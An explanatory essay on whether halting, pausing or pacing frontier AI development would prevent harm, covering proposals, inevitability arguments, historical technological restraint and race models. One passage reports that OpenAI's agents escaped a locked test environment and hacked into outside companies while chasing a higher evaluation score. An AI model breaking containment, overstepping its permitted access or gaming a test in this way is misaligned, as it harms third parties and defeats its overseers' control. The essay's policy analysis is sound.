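# Would Halting AI Prevent Harm? The Argument That Bad Outcomes Come Either Way

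## What does it mean to say that halting AI would not prevent harm?

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and eventually the staff and heads of AI companies have proposed ways to stop or slow the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). Their worries range from misuse and lost jobs to human extinction. The gravest concern superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) and misalignment (when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend).

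A common argument against halting AI is that it wouldn't prevent harm, because somebody would build the technology anyway, the AI already in use would continue to do damage, and people would keep dying of other causes. Halting might even make matters worse. People who argue this way usually conclude that effort is better spent building towards good futures. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Judging them requires knowing what would stop, for how long, and what counts as "not preventing harm".

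### Pause, halt and pacing

People have often argued about halting AI without agreeing on what it means. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on pausing AI, which Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarizes. The participants couldn't agree on what they meant by "pause". One of them, David Manheim, thought afterward that many opponents were objecting to something different from what supporters had in mind.

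A *pause* is a stop to improving frontier AI that is meant to end, either after a set time or once a condition is met. A *halt* is a stop with no end date, but the word also means any stop when the length doesn't matter. *Pacing* is slowing that work without stopping it.

The best-known pause proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a few days later, explained that the proposal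 was not a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no pause followed. By the time the six months ran out, the institute was calling for regulation in a press release titled *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

A pause can also last until a condition is met. On 22 October 2025, more than 800 public figures signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025); the total later passed 71,000. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done "safely and controllably", along with strong public buy-in. This is narrower than a stop on frontier AI, since companies could keep improving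 systems that fall short of superintelligence. It could also last much longer than six months, or indefinitely if scientists never reach consensus. In the press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

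Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a halt. Yudkowsky declined to sign the 2023 letter, writing in TIME that six months was better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. The companion website to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a model agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Under it, states would neither build superintelligence nor permit work that materially advances towards it, because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025 and is the size at which the treaty's monitoring would begin, would have to run at full capacity for about two years to reach that limit.

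The treaty would have "unlimited duration", which makes it a halt. But the people proposing it, who are the best-known advocates of a halt, neither expect nor want it to last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the same website, answers "No". It argues that researchers would eventually find cheaper ways to make AI, or some rogue group would get round the restrictions, and that either way time would "drag humanity into the future". The advocates hope to use the decades gained to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, so that more capable people can attempt the problem later. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* suggests that eighty years "might well be enough".

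Pacing AI development became a prominent demand in July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. A week later, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and senior executives were among the signatories, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

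The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) and thought so many people could sign it because of this restraint. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who expected that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, signed it, as did a colleague who posts as viemccoy and opposes any stop. Soares complained that the wording understated the danger. In their notes to the draft treaty, he and Yudkowsky had already advised against smaller steps that only keep the option of a shutdown open. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further than the letter and argued for slowing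 down.

These proposals differ enough that an objection to one may not apply to another. For example, "other countries would catch up" is a stronger objection to an open-ended stop by one country than to a six-month pause or a treaty that binds every country.

### The argument, step by step

Set out in order, the case against halting runs like this:

1. **Someone will build advanced AI anyway.** In September 2026 President Trump refused to slow down for fear of losing the American lead over China, and Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026). If one company or country stops, others carry on.
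2. **AI that already exists will go on doing harm.** A stop on training new models leaves the old ones running. The Future of Life Institute conceded as much in 2023, listing discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among the harms that AI of any capacity creates.
3. **Other dangers and ordinary deaths will continue.** War, pandemics, disease and ageing don't wait for AI policy, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that every path open to humanity carries risk, as Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).
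4. **A pause adds risks of its own.** Alexander describes two. Chips keep improving during a pause, so companies may make one sudden jump when it ends; the usual name for this backlog of unused chips or methods is an overhang. And the developers most likely to obey are the ones who care most about safety, so a badly enforced pause hands their lead to the rest.
5. **Therefore people should put their effort into building towards good futures.**

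In the opening claim, "anyway" can mean different things. It can mean that governments will never agree to a halt. That may be true, but it's a prediction about politics, and it has no bearing on what a halt would do if it happened. "Anyway" can also mean that governments would adopt a halt but developers would evade it, or that the halt would hold for a while and then end. Both of these affect how much harm a halt would prevent, by different amounts. A halt that collapsed in a month would achieve very little, but one that held for forty years could prevent much more harm, even if superintelligence came at the end of it.

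### No harm, not all harm, more harm

People draw three conclusions from these premises, often without noticing when they switch between them: that a halt would prevent no harm, that it would not prevent all harm, and that it would do more harm than it prevents.

A halt would almost certainly not prevent all harm, but very little follows from that. Seat belts are useful even though they don't prevent all road deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the point without changing their proposed treaty. Yet most of the vivid evidence in the debate supports only this conclusion. When people hear about the fraud, biased decisions or cancer deaths that would continue under a halt, they come away thinking that halting is useless.

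The harm that a halt prevents is the difference between the harm that would occur without the halt and the harm that would occur with it. Judging whether a halt would prevent harm therefore requires estimating the harm in both futures, not just the halted one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe from any cause over some period is 30% if AI development continues. Under a halt, suppose there is a 5% chance of catastrophe from dangers unrelated to AI, such as pandemics, and a 7% chance from developers who build dangerous AI in spite of the halt. The total risk under the halt is then about 12% (1 − 0.95 × 0.93 = 11.65% if the two are independent). The halt would not have made the world safe, but it would have reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 18 percentage points.

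Changing a single number, the danger from evasion, is enough to produce each of the stronger conclusions:

| Chance of catastrophe through evasion | Total chance under the halt | Compared with 30% | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | about 12% | 18 points lower | The halt prevents much harm, though not all |
| 26% | about 30% | no change | The halt prevents no harm |
| 40% | 43% | 13 points higher | The halt does more harm than it prevents |

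So the argument can succeed, but it needs figures for these risks, or at least reasons to think they are large. If other dangers stand at 5%, evasion would have to carry a risk of about 26% to make this halt worthless. Someone who thinks secret developers would be both common and reckless might accept that figure, but others will find it far too high. The 30% is also open to dispute. Soares, objecting to the wording of the July 2026 letter, described experts as split between a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance above 90%.

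The subtraction also changes what the separate premises can prove. Harm that happens equally in both futures cancels out. If a chatbot already on the market misleads as many people with a halt as without one, that harm counts neither for the halt nor against it. A pause could even reduce that sort of harm, since the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called on developers to turn to making existing systems safer and more accurate. Ordinary deaths cancel too, unless advanced AI would have prevented some of them, for example by finding a cure. Those deaths would then count as harm from halting, and the premise about ordinary deaths would become a serious argument that a halt does more harm than good.

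Alexander made a comparison of this kind. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and guessed that without AI there was a more than 50% chance that within a century humanity would be dead or far into social and economic decline. He still thought short, well-designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the danger of decline, and he didn't conclude from his estimates that everyone should hurry. His two figures also cover different harms. The first covers only the destruction of the world, while the second includes impoverishment and political decay, which people can survive and perhaps reverse. A fair comparison needs the same kinds of harm over the same period on both sides.

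### State hazard and step hazard

Time matters because some dangers grow with waiting and others don't. If a family lives in a house with faulty wiring, a fire could start any night, so the longer they stay, the more likely they are to have one. This is a *state hazard*, a danger that builds up with time spent in a situation. If they hire an electrician to rewire the house, the job could also go badly wrong, but the chance of that is about the same whether it's done this month or next year. This is a *step hazard*, a danger that comes from making a change, however long the change takes.

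Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction between state and step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. The entry gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. For AI, each advance to a more capable system is a step.

A halt avoids the danger that comes with each new step in AI, because nobody takes the step. It also keeps the world from entering a new and possibly worse state, such as living for years alongside AI that can do far more damage in the wrong hands. But it doesn't end the state hazards that people already live with, and the risk from these accumulates over time. If a danger has a yearly chance *h* of causing catastrophe, the chance that it does so at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ. If the 5% from other dangers in the invented example covers twenty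 years, the yearly risk is about a quarter of one per cent, and a century of waiting at that rate would carry a risk of about 23%. A world that kept developing AI would face the same dangers from war and pandemics over that century, unless AI reduced them.

Economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have put both kinds of hazard into formal models. In one model from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of ending in disaster. Stagnation lowers the danger in this model because people never run the later experiments, but changing only the dates of the experiments makes no difference. In the 2025 version of the paper, they also point out that stagnation is not perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists.

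How much this counts against a halt depends on the sizes of the two hazards, which people disagree about. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that in 2014 Bostrom considered the state hazards of the pre-AI world low compared with the step hazard of AI. Alexander puts them much higher, guessing more than 50% in a century.

The distinction also separates a halt, which avoids the step for as long as it lasts, from a pause, which postpones it. Postponement alone gains nothing. A family that waits a year and then hires the same electrician for the same job runs the same risk from the job, and also lives with the bad wiring for an extra year. The wait may be worth it if they spend the year finding a better electrician.

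## Would advanced AI be built anyway?

Some people argue that halting AI is pointless because someone will eventually build advanced AI anyway, so a halt can only delay it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives the fullest defence of this view. The three worked at Epoch AI, which Fortune describes as a nonprofit industry watchdog, before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy.

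### The case for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues think humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone decides now. They see humanity as more like a stream running down into a valley than the ship's captain people like to picture. In this comparison, bans and subsidies are barriers that delay the water but don't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

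They argue that technologies form a tree of dependencies that people discover rather than design. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example. They also argue that when a technology gives quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, whoever adopts it pulls ahead and everyone else has to follow. Because AI could in principle do any job, they argue, a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

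*Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable* quotes at length from Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who describe a version of this idea called "military-economic adaptationism". In their account, competition between states shapes technology much as natural selection shapes animals, and a state that declines a decisive weapon falls behind one that builds it. Because this can happen without anyone wanting the technology, the argument is harder to answer than the claim about dependencies, which almost no one disputes.

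Barnett and colleagues' main historical evidence is that people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. *Convergence*, a chapter of the technology writer Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* (2010), collects many more examples. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, 62% believed that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. Kelly also worked with a statistician to compare the order in which 53 prehistoric inventions appeared in three regions of the Old World. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order, and it fell to 0.85 when they added the Americas. The dates are imprecise, however, and some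 of the agreement is unsurprising because people need blades before they can make axes.

One of Kelly's cases comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept the teams working on nuclear energy apart. Six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, each found the formula for calculating the critical mass needed for a chain reaction. Four treated the formula as theory, two used it in experiments, and only one of those two built a bomb. Kelly concludes that the general idea of an invention is inevitable in roughly its own era, but its particular form is not. For example, at least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, and their designs varied widely.

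### What simultaneous invention leaves open

These cases are good evidence that an invention doesn't depend on any one inventor. They are much weaker evidence that it would arrive if most people stopped trying to make it, because nearly all of them come from fields where several people were trying hard and no one was stopping them. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone papers on the same day because both wanted the patent.

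The psychologist Dean Simonton studied 1,546 cases of discovery and found that the number of independent discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that chance produces when many people each have a small probability of success. If an average of λ people would make a discovery in some period, the chance that nobody makes it is e^(−λ). With six expected discoverers, that chance is about 0.25%. It rises to only 0.7% if one of the six is removed, but to 37% if five are. With one expected discoverer left, the discovery will probably still come, because λ grows as long as anyone keeps working, but it takes six times as long on average. One AI company that withdraws from a crowded field therefore changes very little, while an agreement that covers most of the field could change a great deal.

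Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI models for individual users, replied to Barnett and colleagues section by section in *Technocalvinism*. He named their position after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already chosen who will be saved. Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones but denies that this determines which available inventions people will pursue. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the technologies that several separate civilizations developed. Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys and built long paved roads, yet never made a cart. They lacked draught animals, but they could have used wheelbarrows.

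Technologies are often built long after they become possible. In an Asterisk essay, the maker of a historical "tech tree" of more than 1,550 technologies agrees that technologies descend from one another, but finds some of the dates surprising. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, some thirteen centuries after everything needed to make one was available.

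Barnett and colleagues could answer that an hourglass is hardly a decisive advantage. Drago thinks this reply makes their theory impossible to test, because they could say that any technology people left alone wasn't decisive and that any technology that appeared, even after a thousand years, was inevitable. This objection is only partly fair, because they do specify technologies with large and immediate competitive benefits, and AI fits that description better than the wheelbarrow does. But the narrower claim loses most of its historical support, because aluminium smelting and telephones don't show what happens when governments try to stop a decisive technology.

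Drago also argues that AI came early because of particular choices. Google published the research behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return. To question whether the outcome is desirable, he quotes Barnett's earlier estimate of a two in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence level within a hundred years. Drago hopes that AI that assists workers can compete with AI that replaces them, but he admits that both visions are speculative.

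Another objection is that small causes can have large effects. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. A different officer might have reported an attack. If single decisions can matter this much, two histories that start out alike may turn out very differently. *Human agency at stake*, a later contribution to the same debate, calls the point "a valuable correction to fatalism". The point is strong when the question is whether civilization survives a dangerous technology, but weaker when the question is whether the technology appears, since Petrov's decision did not affect whether missiles were invented.

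### Technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the idea that the world follows a fixed path. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over worries about safety or ethics, including human cloning, nuclear energy and several kinds of medical research. Economic pressure can be weak even when nobody objects to a technology. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that mould kills bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

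Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance, gathered further examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) and later put the list at about 160 candidate cases of restraint, ranging from radioactive "death dust" to an early Soviet internet. He warns that many need further study, and some look doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries might explain it just as well. The list could also be too short, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few traces and is easier to overlook than a failed arms treaty.

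Barnett and colleagues, in turn, list bans that failed. Catholic monarchs couldn't contain the printing press, Britain couldn't keep its industrial machinery from leaking abroad, and the United States gave up trying to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In all three cases the technology already existed and the authorities were trying to stop it from spreading. The main aim of a halt on frontier AI would be to stop people from inventing something new, which AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes as much easier.

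They regard nuclear weapons as the true test, because no substitute comes close. But by Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Only a few states went on to build the bomb.

Human germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit, comes closest to being a technology under restraint today. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited twins. According to Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, China changed its law and sent him to prison for three years. Flinn (2025), in *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*, reported that the practice was illegal in the United States, across Europe and in much of the rest of the world. Three professional and industry bodies called for a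 ten-year global moratorium in 2025, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call that November. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, cite a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unsettled ethical questions as the reasons.

The restraint covers births but exempts much of the laboratory work. In June, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) described research in which scientists edited single-cell human embryos. Undark (2026) named three startups hoping to work on embryo editing, one of which, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March. By September its co-founder Cathy Tie was running another, Origin Genomics, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026). The restraint has lasted for the eight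 years since He Jiankui's announcement, but it may not last that long again. As with a halt on AI, a small team could break it, and many countries have to uphold it separately. But the incentives are very different, because an edited child takes twenty years to grow up, whereas an AI company can sell a better model the week it is ready. Barnett and colleagues make much the same point about human cloning, the one case they accept as an apparent counterexample.

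The restraint on biological weapons has lasted longer. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons took effect in 1975. Germ weapons are slow and unpredictable and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret programme until around the end of the Cold War. The ban has held for most countries for half a century, but it did not stop a superpower that was willing to cheat. If governments came to see superintelligence as a weapon that would harm its maker, they would have similar reasons to avoid it. At present most see AI as a source of wealth and power, whereas no one expected biological weapons to bring economic gains.

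Governments have restrained nuclear power even though it was profitable. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that Italy banned it outright and that American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. A table of cases by AI Impacts dates the start of the restraint to 1964, 1987 or 2011, depending on the country, and estimates the value forgone at $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. Local protests grew into national movements, which accidents such as Chernobyl strengthened. The restraint also reinforced itself, because building fewer plants meant fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

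Large AI data centres, like nuclear power stations, are expensive and hard to hide. But countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead, and France kept building reactors. The dangers also differ. Two reactors are roughly twice as risky as one, so preventing half of them prevents about half the danger. If a single AI system could endanger everybody, stopping half the projects might achieve far less.

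Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, comes closest to AI in potential value. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. No country has deployed it, and opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. The taboo among researchers weakened quickly after the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Norms of this kind work best when a field is small and at an early stage, and AI has been past that stage for a long time.

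AI combines quick private profits, military value and many capable developers, which none of the four technologies does. Maas draws a similar contrast, and thinks restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public already disliked it. He saw the history as a reason to be less pessimistic about restraint, but did not claim it would be easy. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a version of his essay for a different forum, he added that he did not yet think restraint was warranted for AI.

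### Arrival, timing, form and control

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean that it will be built eventually, at a certain time, in a certain form, or under the control of certain people. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The strongest version of the claim that advanced AI would be built anyway is that somebody will probably build superintelligence eventually, if it is possible and research continues. Nick Bostrom makes a similar claim about all important basic capabilities in his "technological completion conjecture", which Cremer and Kemp discuss. His claim holds only if technological development does not cease, so it can't show that development will continue forever. Even Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect their treaty to last forever, so almost nobody disputes that AI would arrive eventually.

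The evidence suggests, however, that inventions can arrive much later than they might have. Fleming's mould went undeveloped for eleven years, and the hourglass appeared more than a millennium after it could have been made. Several physicists were close to the theory of relativity, yet Kelly cites a biographer's guess that without Albert Einstein it would have taken at least another ten years. Barnett and colleagues themselves write that "delaying or regulating" a transformative technology may be possible, so a halt that relied only on delay would contradict very little in their essay.

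The form of AI is partly open. Kelly's light bulb example suggests that the details of an invention vary a great deal even when the general idea does not. Barnett and colleagues argue that systems that replace workers will eventually outcompete systems that assist them, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any humans. They may well be right about the long run, but their argument does not settle whether such systems will pursue the goals their developers intended, which is the aspect of their form that most worries safety researchers.

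Who controls a technology is the least settled question of all. Six wartime teams found the same formula, but only one country got the bomb during the war. A commenter discussing the Mechanize essay under a post by Kulveit gave the example of silk production, which China kept from spreading westward for centuries even though foreigners had a strong incentive to learn it. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose author calls himself a technodeterminist, makes the point with the British Empire. He thinks Britain was always going to lose its colonies, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the break in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

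### The Idle Argument

Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, it doesn't follow that halting it temporarily is pointless.

Cicero recorded an ancient version of this step, known as the Idle Argument, in *On Fate* in 44 BC. According to the argument, if you are ill and fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other must be fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. The argument got its name because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

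The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate governs everything, but he still rejected the argument. He replied that fate often settles an outcome together with the actions that lead to it. If Laius is destined to have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. A man destined to wrestle at Olympia will need an opponent. And if you are destined to recover from an illness, it may be because you are also destined to call the doctor. The argument's mistake is to conclude from fate alone that the outcome will happen whether or not you act.

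People make the same mistake when they infer from "AI will arrive" that "AI will arrive whether or not anyone stops it". Nearly all the evidence that new technologies arrive comes from cases where people were trying to invent them. Their argument is weaker than that of Barnett and colleagues, who name a cause, competition, that they expect to defeat any permanent ban. Whether rivalry with China or secret projects would defeat a ban depends on enforcement. But Barnett and colleagues also write that the only real choice is to hasten the change or wait for others to begin it, which omits delay, an option they allow elsewhere.

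*The inevitability fetish* compares AI to death, which nobody can prevent but most people try to postpone. A delay can also change what kind of AI arrives. One commenter on Kulveit's post observed that a car travelling at 60 miles an hour can stop by braking or by hitting a wall, and that the difference matters to the passengers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI. Suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive in three years, or in eight if governments impose a five-year pause. Suppose it carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, which would drop to 10% if researchers found a reliable way to control it, and that they have an 8% chance of finding one each year. Other dangers, such as war and pandemics, add a 0.25% risk for each year the world waits. The example also assumes, in favour of hurrying, that a superintelligence that goes well would end those other dangers.

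| | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that researchers find the method in time | 22% | 49% |
| Risk of catastrophe from the AI itself | 25.6% | 20.3% |
| Risk from other dangers during the extra five years | none | 1.2% |
| Total risk | 25.6% | 21.3% |

Superintelligence arrives in both columns unless some other catastrophe comes first, yet the pause lowers the total risk by about four percentage points. On these numbers, the pause would help as long as the five extra years raised the chance of finding the method by more than about five points. If researchers learned nothing in that time, the total risk would rise to 26.5%, and the pause would do slightly more harm than good. Whether the pause helps therefore depends on what people do with the time, even if superintelligence is certain to arrive. Grace suspects that many people skip this calculation because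 they assume a delay is worthless unless it lasts forever.

### If I don't, someone else will

Individuals also use inevitability as an excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons may agree that the work is bad but say that someone else would do it if he refused. Glover took this seriously. If an equally able person really would do exactly the same work, refusing doesn't change the result, and Glover didn't think that avoiding personal involvement was always a good enough reason to refuse. But he thought that people use the excuse too readily and overlook side effects, such as the influence of a refusal on others.

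Glover's most famous example concerns contributions that seem too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral scruples, so each takes one bean from every plate. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even if nobody could detect that share. An engineer who brings superintelligence forward by an hour is in a similar position if a thousand others do the same.

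Replaceability is also a matter of degree. Drago cites reports that Meta offered one AI researcher $1 billion, then raised the offer to $1.5 billion after the researcher refused. Companies don't bid that much for people they could easily replace. If the next-best candidate is slower, a refusal delays the work a little, and the example above shows how a delay can matter.

The excuse "if I don't, someone else will" fails as an objection to a general halt because it assumes that everyone else carries on. It can be true of each AI company separately and still be false of all of them together. Any one of Kelly's six wartime teams could have dropped out without stopping the formula, for example, but all six dropping out would have stopped it. Someone who uses the excuse against a treaty has to argue that the treaty would fail to bind the others.

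The inevitability argument also counts against trying to speed AI up. Barnett and colleagues end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this odd, since an inevitable event shouldn't need help. They could reply that AI will arrive regardless but that their company can affect when. That reply assumes the date matters, so they would need to explain why earlier is better. *Water Above the Ocean*, which is fairly optimistic about how AI will turn out, also calls for such an explanation and objects to people who present themselves as "innocent agents of gravity".

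In the discussion under Kulveit's post, Barnett gave reasons that have little to do with inevitability. He thinks a violent takeover by AI is unlikely and that a pause would not make it meaningfully less likely. Even if a pause did help, he would accept the risk because faster medical progress could save billions of lives.

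## Could a halt be enforced, and at what cost?

When one company stops improving its AI, its rivals can hire its researchers and win over its customers, so some of the work continues elsewhere. The same can happen between countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expected the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

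Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Neither had changed course by September 2026, when Trump prioritized the American lead in AI and Beijing spoke of fearmongering.

### How long one country could stop

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, considered an example where the leading country is four to eight months ahead. It supposed that the follower would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains how catching up can take longer than the lead.

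A follower makes progress through its own research and by borrowing ideas from the leader. Gan assumes that borrowing closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer, and near the end the follower has to rely on its own work. If *G* is the gap when the leader stops, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* is the share of the gap that borrowing closes each month, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up fit this formula only if borrowing supplies about 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan inferred that share from the other two figures rather than measuring it. A follower that depended mostly on its own research would catch up much sooner.

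The leader can gain a lot from those 12 months. Gan starts from a very dangerous scenario, in which the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader spends a year-long pause on safety research, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. But these results assume that the first country to build AI better than any human expert then removes the danger from both countries' systems. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country has finished, even a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79%, compared with 7% under the original assumption.

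Slowing down at the wrong moment can increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan tested a rule that makes the leader slow down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowered the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but with a rival racing, it raised the global chance from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader when AI is already very capable, which lets the rival catch up at the most dangerous stage.

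Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause for only as long as its lead lasts, because such a pause needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is currently unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is a few months long.

### Why rivals keep going

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why such an agreement should be hard to get when both sides want one.

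In their model, two identical firms improve their technologies at the same speed, and either can stop permanently. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

While the risk is small compared with the profits, each firm does best to continue whatever the other does. Later, each prefers to stop as long as the other stops too. If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, both stop, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and will have no reason to continue alone. They stop no later than the point where moving ahead of a stopped rival no longer raises profits fast enough to outweigh the risk of disaster.

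Even then, competition leads the firms to develop the technology further than they would without it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, pushing ahead raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 + *γ*/2 when the two firms are level, where *γ* measures how strongly the market rewards the better product. The disaster rate is 0.2*e*^(0.4*t*), where *t* is how far the technology has advanced. With *γ* = 0 there is no rivalry, and development ends at *t* = 1.0. With *γ* = 1 it ends between *t* = 1.9 and *t* = 3.5. The disaster rate at *t* = 3.5 is about 2.7 times the rate at *t* = 1.0.

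The result is far worse if news of a stop travels slowly, because a firm that stops first falls behind its rival and the danger continues until the rival finds out. When the news is slow enough, racing forever becomes self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain. Distrust can have the same effect. In a simpler version of the model, each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic who never stops, and if the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. Faster monitoring usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

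In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, gives an example with two countries. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may well not be worth that.

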